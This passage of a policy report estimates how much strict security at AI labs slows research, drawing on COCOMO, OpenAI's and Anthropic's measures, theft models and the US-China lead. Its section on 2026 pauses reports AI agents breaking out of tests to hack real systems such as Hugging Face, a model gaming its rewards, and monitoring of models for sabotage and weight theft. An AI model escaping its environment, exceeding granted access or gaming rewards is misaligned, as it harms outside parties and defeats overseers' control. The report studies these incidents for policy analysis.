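Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their security levels on expert judgment. Ten people attended a two-day workshop and ten others contributed separately. The RAND team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Participants judged which attacks each kind of adversary could carry out and how well security measures would stop them. The team compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This method tests whether the controls match the threats, but it does not measure lost research time.

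The experts agree that strict security has major drawbacks, which is useful evidence even though most of them are security specialists. They disagree about whether the benefits outweigh those drawbacks. Better estimates of the slowdown would not be enough to settle this, because the answer also depends on how valuable a particular company's secrets are.

The best-known model for estimating software costs is COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. It estimates the work a program needs from its size, then multiplies the result by factors for the conditions the programmers work in. Boehm based these factors partly on 63 completed projects and partly on judgment. Later versions for US defense software multiplied the estimate by 1.10 if the project was classified. With the same staff, a classified project would progress about 9 percent more slowly.

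This factor covers only part of the burden, because COCOMO counts poor tools and long waits separately. In the 1981 model, a project takes about 20 percent more work with ordinary tools than with very good ones. It takes about 32 percent more if programmers wait over 12 hours for each computer job than if they get results interactively. A project that became classified and underwent both changes would take 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.32, or about 1.75 times the original work, so it would progress about 43 percent more slowly.

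The range from 9 to 43 percent is rough. Nine percent is probably too low for levels 4 and 5, where researchers would lose much more than they do on an ordinary classified software project. The 43 percent figure applies only if every job involves a long wait, which might be true inside a weight enclave but not for experiments in the wider network. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, although someone with poor tools and long waits may be slowed by both at once.

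COCOMO was also designed for programs whose purpose is known in advance, such as payroll software, whereas Chen doesn't know whether her data mix will work. The model has no factor for ideas that researchers miss because they aren't allowed to talk to each other. Programmers in 1981 had no AI assistants to lose, so the penalty for inferior tools could be much larger now.

### Preparing before the switch

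A company might avoid much of the disruption by preparing for SL5 long before needing it. The SL5 Task Force's project outline, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, sets the goal of being able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The task force also thinks that, without a special effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems reach the thresholds for automating AI research.

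Some preparation barely disturbs researchers. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short set of proposals for a company's chief information security officer, describes three kinds of work that could start early. One is work that takes a long time but has no effect until the final step, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unused.

The company can also find out what an air gap would disrupt before it disconnects from the internet. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they use and look for replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Otherwise, each missing website would become an urgent problem after the disconnection.

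Tools that researchers have to use every day need the most trial and error. A company could build a safer way to access model weights and improve it as engineers try it and complain, while they can still go back to their usual method. If the company waited for an emergency, it would have to force everyone to use the first version. Early trials could make the switch less disruptive and also reduce the later slowdown, since a well-designed tool saves time for as long as people use it.

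Preparation can't remove delays that a rule is meant to cause. Chen isn't allowed to read a recipe that the company has decided to hide from her, however good the software is. A faster approval system can shorten her wait for a summary, but the summary will still leave things out.

Preparing staff may also be harder than preparing buildings. Under the SL5 standard, staff must disclose a detailed personal history and undergo new checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. Those at the middle level and above must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. A company that vets its staff early avoids a rush later, but people who dislike the rules may also leave sooner, perhaps for a rival without such rules.

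At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people cleared under a single national system, such as cleared Americans. Thiergart argued that AI companies employ so many foreign researchers, some of them irreplaceable, that they can't rely on US citizens alone. The draft standard leaves open how to screen foreigners to an equivalent level. Without a way to do this, a company might put SL5 into effect within six months and find that some of its best researchers are no longer allowed to do their jobs.

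Nevo suggests that the small pilot data centers in the proposal could be used in an emergency to house models that turn out to be dangerous only after training. Moving the weights there would interrupt little research, but this is only a partial solution because it would not protect insights that had already leaked during training.

A short activation time is valuable mainly because it lets a company delay adopting the full rules. Suppose SL5 slows research by 20 percent, and an unprepared company has to adopt the full rules 18 months earlier than a prepared one to be sure of having them in time. The unprepared company loses 3.6 months of progress during those 18 months, while the prepared company continues at full speed. But the prepared company has weaker protection during that period, so it gains only if spies steal less than 3.6 months of its lead before it switches.

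## What tighter security has cost OpenAI and Anthropic so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their security since 2024. Neither has published a figure for how much research time they lost as a result. The public evidence consists of remarks by anonymous employees, a few sentences in the companies' posts, and some dates on which work stopped and restarted.

Several of the largest disruptions had little to do with theft. In the summer of 2026, both companies paused work because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond their tests and broken into real computer systems. The pauses were meant to protect outsiders from the models, so they are weaker evidence of how much guarding a lead slows a company down than the companies' earlier measures against spies are.

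### OpenAI's closed projects

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had closed its main projects to most of its staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes the system, which OpenAI called "tenting". Employees could see a project's code and data, or discuss it with its team, only after the company had admitted them to that project. For example, employees without clearance for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, could not take part in conversations about it, even in shared office space.

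OpenAI also kept some of its most sensitive technology on offline computers. Its other internal systems could connect to outside networks only with approval. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* dates the first changes to the summer of 2024. They sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using answers copied from ChatGPT to build it.

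The tents got in the way of work. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Under such a rule, an engineer who needs one fact about a project has to join the whole project or do without the fact. The same person said OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to the parts they needed while keeping them out of others, so some of the early friction was probably temporary. The newer approach still takes time, because somebody has to decide who needs what.

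SiliconANGLE adds that the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that some teams were frustrated. But all three articles retell the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence. The Financial Times story includes no estimate of the delay, and employees who complain to a newspaper may dislike a rule more than their colleagues do. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy, and the company denied that it was reacting to a particular breach.

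OpenAI accused DeepSeek of *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. The tents would also have done little to prevent this, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. Tents and offline computers protect weights and unpublished methods. If distillation was DeepSeek's main shortcut, OpenAI accepted slower teamwork to guard against a different kind of theft.

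### Anthropic's 2025 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic put its new model, Claude Opus 4, under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), although it had not yet determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic said that starting early let it test and refine the protections before it depended on them.

The security half of the standard has more than 100 controls and focuses on protecting model weights. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company laptops run only approved programs. Changes to the code that handles weights and security need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature.

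Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and planned to tighten them. To set them, its staff had to find out which data were leaving and why, which helped them detect suspicious transfers. Anthropic wrote in its report on the standard that the limits were a step toward air-gapped networks, where it might eventually have to move weights.

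The report's only direct statement about friction is that the new rules for changing code improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. Anthropic gave no measurement and had an obvious interest in a favorable answer. The statement also covers only the code rules, not waits for access to weights or for the approval of a new program. It is still plausible, since few researchers need the weight file itself.

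In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs. This share is a poor measure of research lost to security, because any large software company needs security staff and few of these people would otherwise have been designing models.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security has been a modest burden, but its protection is limited. It is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, and employees who misuse their access to the weights. Those are the attackers most likely to take a lead away, so Anthropic's experience suggests that security against lesser threats can be a small burden, but doesn't show how much security against a determined state would slow research.

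### Engineers moved to security in 2026

Anthropic next moved about 150 product engineers from other work to security, reliability and privacy, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The move began in April, as Fortune (2026) also reported. That was three months before Anthropic disclosed the first of the agents' break-ins that summer, though the post's date makes the move look like a response to them.

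Anthropic told its staff to put security ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. One reason was the risk of theft, because it had just developed Claude Mythos, which it thought capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It was also running far more autonomous agents than its access rules had been designed for, and its security was not keeping up with the computing infrastructure it was adding.

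During this effort, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also made internal services verify each other's identity and retired old systems that many teams had shared. These steps make theft harder for both spies and runaway AI agents, so nobody can neatly attribute the burden to one threat.

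The account gives only one number, the 150 engineers reassigned, and it mostly reflects lost product work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer. If the average engineer was away for two and a half months, Anthropic gave up about 31 person-years of product development.

The researchers matter more for the lead. Some of them left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning to work on security and safeguards, but Anthropic did not say how many. If one researcher in ten was away for two and a half months, the company lost the equivalent of about a week's work by its whole research staff, or more than three weeks' work if it was one in three. Either would be a one-time loss from the transition. The post does not cover whether the new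 rules also slow researchers who have returned to their old jobs.

In April 2026 Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for roughly a month. It had found that some tasks rewarded cheating, and that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. More than 10 percent of the tasks needed repairs. The freeze had nothing to do with theft, but any drop in Anthropic's research that month could have come from either the freeze or tighter security. The freeze may also have saved time later, since in February the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards.

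### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three tests because an outside partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The table lists what each company paused.

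| Company and work | Why it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face | A limited way to run code returned fairly quickly; other work restarted case by case |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The same attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements after the attack | Until August 28 |
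| OpenAI: work on its next model, Astra, that fell short of new security rules | Signs that Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems by itself | From August 7; much of it was still stopped on August 18 |
| Anthropic: outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | The break-ins during tests | Running again by August 31 |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models | The break-ins during tests | Several weeks; some tasks were still stopped on August 31 |

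Anthropic told reporters that it used the training pauses to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Because the pauses followed Claude's own actions, a company worried only about spies would have had no reason to make them.

The Astra pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls that Astra work had to meet. Most of them, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to tools, confine the model. But the list also includes stronger encryption and protection for the weights, which guard against theft. Foreign intelligence services would obviously want a model that can break into well-defended systems, so fear of theft probably contributed to the decision to pause.

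OpenAI has not published an end date for that pause. *Path to Astra* (2026) said on September 1 that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, 27 days after the pause began. The pause therefore delayed the launch by at most 27 days, or about 7 percent of a 12-month lead. The actual delay was probably shorter, because some Astra work already met the rules and continued. The delay to later models could be longer, because the large run that restarted on August 28 was meant for future versions of Astra.

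OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was consciously slowing research to improve security, according to the trade site Forkast. Neither statement gives the length of the delays. Both also served OpenAI's interest in appearing careful shortly after one of its systems had attacked another firm.

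The only figure OpenAI gave is for monitoring. Software now monitors its most capable models for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or sabotage whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run those models. With a fixed number of chips, the company can do about 17 percent less of that work. If the work took up a third of its chips, OpenAI would lose 5 to 6 percent of its total computing power. Research might slow by less than that, since people and ideas also limit its pace.

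This figure is somewhat relevant to theft, although OpenAI introduced the monitoring for another reason. Thiergart argued in 2025 that a company at SL5 would have to treat its own AI systems as a new kind of insider that might copy the weights or sabotage the data center. A hardened project would then need much of the same isolation and monitoring, and that burden would last as long as it ran capable agents.

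The pauses give mixed evidence on the fear that security hurts safety research most. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so those researchers probably waited less than their colleagues. At Anthropic, some of the first work to stop was safety testing, because the break-ins had happened during hacking tests.

### Comparison with the capability trend

New models have not visibly fallen behind the earlier trend, as they should have if security had slowed research a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. That 17-point gain is slightly more than the 15 or so points expected from Epoch's estimate that the best available score has risen by about 14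 points a year since September 2024.

This makes a very large slowdown unlikely, unless something else offset it. The upper figure from the software cost model COCOMO is a 43 percent slowdown. If security had begun to slow OpenAI by that much just after GPT-5, Astra would have gained fewer than nine points.

Epoch's scores are too imprecise to show a slowdown of a few percent. Five percent of 15 points is less than one point, and two editions of Epoch's table differ by 0.4 points for the same model, o1. A complete two-week stop would reduce progress by about 0.5 points.

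The trend could also already include some slowdown. OpenAI introduced its first tents in the summer of 2024, and Epoch measures the recent trend from that September. If the tents have slowed research by a steady 5 percent ever since, a model that keeps to the trend is evidence only that the burden has not grown much. Meanwhile, companies have bought more chips and given their researchers better AI assistants. A 10 percent gain from those could cancel a 10 percent loss from security and leave the trend unchanged.

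Astra is also an early test of the 2026 measures, because OpenAI was already evaluating it when the August pause began. Most of the work behind its score therefore predates the new rules, and any lasting effect would appear in later models.

OpenAI's scores also can't show what happened to its lead, because its nearest American rival was pausing work in 2026 for much the same reasons.

### How far both companies are from SL5

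Neither company has shown that it has reached SL5, so all these costs come from security measures below that level. In May 2025 Thiergart, who works with security engineers at the leading AI companies, informally estimated that most of these companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4. The companies have since added a good deal of protection.

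Anthropic says it does not meet the standard. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic still does not claim to protect against skilled insiders or governments that attack with newly discovered flaws. According to the blog, Anthropic says no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. The company lists ten controls, including bandwidth limits, two-person approval and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version of the report hides caveats about six of them.

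The report also describes a security failure involving much weaker attackers. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an access key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody got the weights. Using a model without permission is far less serious than stealing it, but the incident shows that a company can harden its own systems and still be exposed through a supplier.

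OpenAI described stronger isolation and encryption in posts in August and September 2026, but it did not claim to meet any of RAND's security levels or say which attackers the measures are meant to stop. It keeps only part of its technology on offline computers, which is less isolation than SL5 requires.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that it updates through the year, that early discussions had left it skeptical about adopting isolated networks within one to two years. It also postponed a study of them from May to September so that the same people could work on ordinary security improvements. This is some evidence that isolated networks have serious drawbacks, since Anthropic expects that very powerful AI may arrive in the same one to two years and would have good reason to want the protection.

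On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that its study had produced prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security. Anthropic runs real tasks in them to test how much the restrictions reduce productivity. The study can compare the same work with and without the restrictions, so it measures the slowdown more directly than any other public project. Anthropic has not released any results.

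When results appear, the tests will probably understate how much tighter security slows research. Anthropic left out the physical security controls that would go with such a network, so nobody in the trial has to work in a guarded room or wait for an escort. A trial of workflows also can't easily count missed ideas. Anthropic plans to use isolated environments first for inference (running finished models), which would protect the weights there while most researchers keep working outside the air gap.

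## Why a company that hardens alone may protect little

OpenAI and Anthropic each have domestic rivals with models about as good as their own, so either would probably fall behind if it alone adopted much stricter security. The stricter security may also do little to protect the country's lead, because a foreign state could steal from the rival that overtook it.

### Three companies and a thief

Suppose three American companies, A, B and C, are equally advanced, and a foreign state can steal from any of them that hasn't hardened. A hardens, which slows its research by 20 percent. After a year it has made 9.6 months of progress and is 2.4 months behind the others. The foreign state then steals B's model, which is better than A's. The country's lead over the foreign state is no larger than if A had done nothing.

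A would protect more if it started ahead. If it led B by six months, it would also lead a thief who had B's model by six months. But the slowdown would shrink that lead by 2.4 months a year, so B would catch up after two and a half years. A can also protect any insight that B and C haven't found.

Each company that hardens adds more to the country's protection than the one before. Suppose the thief has an even chance of success against each unhardened company and no chance against a hardened one. If nobody hardens, the thief has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one model. That falls to 75 percent once A hardens, 50 percent once B does too, and zero once C joins them. The first company to harden removes only a quarter as much risk as the last, yet it loses more ground because its rivals are still working at full speed. It may achieve even less than this, since a state that can break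 into one company can probably break into a similar one.

### The case for accepting the delay together

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this a tragedy of the commons in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on advanced AI. He argued that security that slows research by 10 percent might hurt one company against its competitors, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted it. He thought American research was far ahead of Chinese research, and that keeping 90 percent of its speed as an advantage was clearly better than having no advantage because spies stole everything immediately.

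Aschenbrenner used 10 percent as an illustration and gave no evidence for it. It looks low for the measures he wanted, which included having all researchers work in rooms built for secret intelligence and requiring several people to approve any code before it runs. COCOMO, the software cost model, implies a 9 percent slowdown for even an ordinary classified project. His comparison also assumes that thieves get everything immediately, which rarely happens. But his argument for sharing the burden doesn't depend on either assumption, only on theft harming the country more than a shared slowdown would.

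Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, made a similar argument about SL5 in 2025. He expects SL5 to slow development a lot, so a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. He thinks this is why companies aren't planning to adopt it and why strong security requires coordination. He admits that he doesn't know the details of the burdens SL5 would impose and is relaying impressions from conversations with security people. His claim is evidence of what some specialists believe, but not an independent estimate of the slowdown.

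The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the general point. In it, three companies each choose how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. When one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit that a common rule would bring.

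Gan's model covers the pace of research but not theft, and many of its inputs come from one imagined scenario. Theft could make restraint by a single company even less useful. A company that slows down alone still makes its own work safer, but if it is the only one to tighten security, a thief can steal from another company instead.

### Whether government work could repay the company

Stein-Perlman acknowledges that a company that hardens alone might become the US government's favored AI company. Government contracts could then pay for more chips, which could make up for slower work. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so doubling the speed takes four times as much computing power. On that assumption, a company slowed by 10 percent needs about 23 percent more computing power to keep up with its rivals, and one slowed by 20 percent needs about 56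 percent more. The contracts would have to be very large to cover the increase at a company that already spends billions of dollars on chips.

Hardening early could also help A if the government later forces strict security on everyone, as Aschenbrenner expects. Suppose a sudden switch would delay B and C by four months each, while A has already switched gradually with almost no delay from the transition itself. A 20 percent slowdown sets A back four months over 20 months, so A comes out ahead if the government acts before those 20 months are up. But A could get much of this advantage by preparing to turn on SL5 quickly and leaving it off for now, as Stein-Perlman recommends.

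A would have a harder time earning its customers' trust. Stein-Perlman points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level. Government inspectors with clearances could examine its systems, but most customers would have to take its word for it.

Companies may also face little punishment for weak security. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders expected "at most" a mild penalty for it, but expected to lose their power and their chance at glory if they tightened security and fell behind. The researcher stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and Harris and Harris note that not everyone shares his view.

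### What the companies promise

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all refer to their rivals in their safety policies. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the 2025 policies of the other two, as AI Lab Watch describes them.

| Company | Planned security | How it depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 for more dangerous models, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry | Anthropic will do more, and delay its work if necessary, if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
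| Google DeepMind, 2025 | About SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do, all as recommendations | Google DeepMind may not follow the recommendations unless other companies adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A "High" standard, and a "Critical" one to be defined later | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

None of them promises SL5. Google DeepMind recommends about SL4 once AI does nearly all AI research with little human help. SL4 isn't designed to stop a state's top-priority operations.

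Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company also planned a future standard that would protect model weights from states. In February 2026, it dropped the implied pledge to pause and moved protection at about SL4 into its recommendations for the whole industry.

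The earlier promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Under the rewritten policy, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this is more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not follow in practice, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

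Anthropic justifies the change by citing A's problem, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so anything less from Anthropic would be insufficient by its own standard. Both points can be right, because a company may know that its security is inadequate and still think that improving it alone would make matters worse.

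The clause about a clear lead fits the three-company example well. Under it, Anthropic would delay its work only while it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, which is when one company's security protects the most. The clause applies only to extremely capable models, such as one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

Another clause could help good security spread. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. But it doesn't promise to delay its work to do this, so the clause would do more to spread a better login system than an air gap that slows research.

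Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 1, 2027, though this is a public goal and not a hard commitment. But it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but such models could still arrive before some of the security meant to protect them.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models rated High before release, and for those rated Critical during development as well. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI therefore can't match the least careful company, but it could lower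 its safeguards to just above that company's level.

It is hard to say what level that would be. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman argues that OpenAI's published principles are too general for anyone to evaluate its security. His impression is that the High standard amounts to SL2 or slightly better. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework. It had found preliminary signs that Astra might be its first Critical model for cyberattacks, and the 2025 policy had left the Critical standard for later.

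Clauses like these could lower standards across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. If each company may relax its security because another has, they can all end up less secure without breaking a promise. California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but the law doesn't create a common level of security, because a company that promises little can easily comply.

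### A common rule for the leading companies

A government could share the burden by requiring the same security of every leading company, paying for it, or merging the companies into one project. The table shows how each remedy would affect A, B and C if hardening stopped all theft but slowed research by 20 percent, and if public money could remove half of that slowdown. The merged project has three times the computing power of one company, and its speed follows Gan's square-root rule.

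| Arrangement | A's progress in a year | B's progress in a year | Companies a thief can rob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardens alone | 9.6 months | 12 months | B and C |
| Common rule | 9.6 months | 9.6 months | None |
| Common rule with public payment | 10.8 months | 10.8 months | None |
| One merged project | 16.6 months | Part of the same project | None |

Under a common rule, A slows down just as much as it would alone, but it keeps its place because B and C slow down too. In practice, the three might not slow equally. A company that has its own AI coding assistant or employs few foreign researchers would lose less time than one that relies on another company's assistant and on many foreign researchers.

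The main objection to a common American rule is that it doesn't bind foreign rivals. If A hardens alone, the best American research continues at full speed at B and C. Under a common rule, all three slow down, and a foreign company working at full speed gains 2.4 months on them every year. If spies get past the security anyway, the country is worse off than without the rule.

The rule must also cover enough companies. Suppose a fourth American company, D, is three months behind the others and exempt. A thief who takes D's model is only three months behind the leaders, and D catches up with them after 15 months. Extending the rule to D would solve this, but the government would have to keep adding smaller companies as they approached the leaders. Any company that publishes its weights would also have to stop, because anyone could download its model without stealing it.

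Companies would also need to know that their rivals were complying. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. If the audits examined security closely, they could give each company some assurance about its rivals. But Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, so a company that skimped on security to gain time would risk little beyond its reputation.

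An international rule could remove the foreign advantage and perhaps some of the need for security. Anthropic suggests in its recommendations for the industry that companies under a credible common safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. They could then design their security for the strongest attackers outside the regime. This would help most if China joined, but the United States would have to trust that Chinese intelligence had stopped stealing models, which is much harder to verify than how a data center operates.

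### Paying companies for security

Public funding can reduce the part of the slowdown caused by a shortage of people or equipment. It could pay for more staff to review researchers' requests and more chips to monitor AI agents. But it can't make up for what researchers lose when compartments hide information from them.

Some of the help would have to be services rather than money. Aschenbrenner argued that private companies lack the government's expertise against foreign spies and its legal power to vet staff and threaten leakers with prison. He cited a security expert's estimate that even a private crash program would probably fail to stop China from stealing the weights if China made the theft its top priority, and that reducing the chance of theft to single digits would require more or less a government project. A company that received only money might therefore slow its research by adding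 security and still have its model stolen.

If the government paid only A, the thief could also still steal from B. The government would have to offer the money to every leading company and require the same standard of each, which amounts to a common rule with a subsidy.

Even then, the payment might not persuade a company that expects a huge reward for finishing first. In Gan's main scenario, competition for that reward explains most of the extra catastrophe risk from racing. A subsidy could cover a company's security bills and leave it with almost as much reason to hurry. It would also give public money to some of the world's richest companies, which might spend it on work they had already planned.

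### One merged national project

A merged project could safely give up more time to security. A can't safely give up even one month if B is level with it, but if both belong to the same project, only the lead over foreign rivals matters. The project could also stop duplicating work and combine the companies' chips. In the example, it could accept a slowdown of up to 42 percent and still advance as fast as one company does without hardening. That figure depends on the square-root rule, which Gan assumed rather than estimated, and on the project running as efficiently as a company.

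Based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, Harris and Harris argue that AI research should be secured this way. They think foreign spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". If they're right, slowing down would lose little. But spies who have got into a company may not have copied all its work, and China would still need chips and engineers to use what they took.

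A merged project could lose many of its researchers. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and a background check can take months or even years. If the best people left for unhardened startups or foreign companies, the project could slow down and lose its secrets.

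Nevo replies that only small groups would work under SL5's strictest rules, because most work doesn't need direct access to the newest model's weights. This would limit the departures if the project mainly guarded weights, but protecting its algorithmic insights could restrict many more people.

Merging wouldn't make the project secure right away either. Harris and Harris want a new data center with security built in from the start, but they warn that essential infrastructure takes years to build and that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key components. If the project began in existing buildings, it might have three companies' computing power before it had adequate security.

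A merged project would also be a single target. A spy in one of three separate companies learns mainly that company's methods. If the three merged and let their teams talk freely, one well-placed researcher could learn the best methods of all three, as Fuchs heard about other groups' work at Los Alamos. Compartmentalizing the teams would reduce that danger but bring back some of the duplicated work the merger was meant to end.

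## How fast a slower leader is caught, compared with theft

If all the leading American companies worked under the same security, the important lead would be over foreign rivals, mainly Chinese ones. In 2026 that lead was probably about six months. If security slowed American research by 10 percent, the lead would last five years. With a 22 percent slowdown, it would last a little over two. A theft could remove most of the lead at once, but might never happen.

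The calculation behind these figures is original to this report. The arithmetic is simple, but several inputs are assumptions because nobody has measured them.

### The size of the American lead

Most public estimates of the lead come from three groups. Epoch AI compares models on its capabilities index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers one of the strongest. The third group is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose results Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a more recent Epoch AI analysis, looks only at hacking and related skills.

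Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries.

| Source | Models that trail | Skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | General | About 8 |
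| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because the testers used different tests. On public mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of the leading American models, because all of these models answer nearly every question correctly. CAISI also has a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80 percent for Mythos Preview. A company can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones.

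Companies' own results tend to make the gap look small. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But when government testers had Kimi K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

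News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which is little help in estimating the lead in months. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, put the top models 2.7 percent apart. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar gap on a set of tests called LiveBench. But on another index that autumn, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

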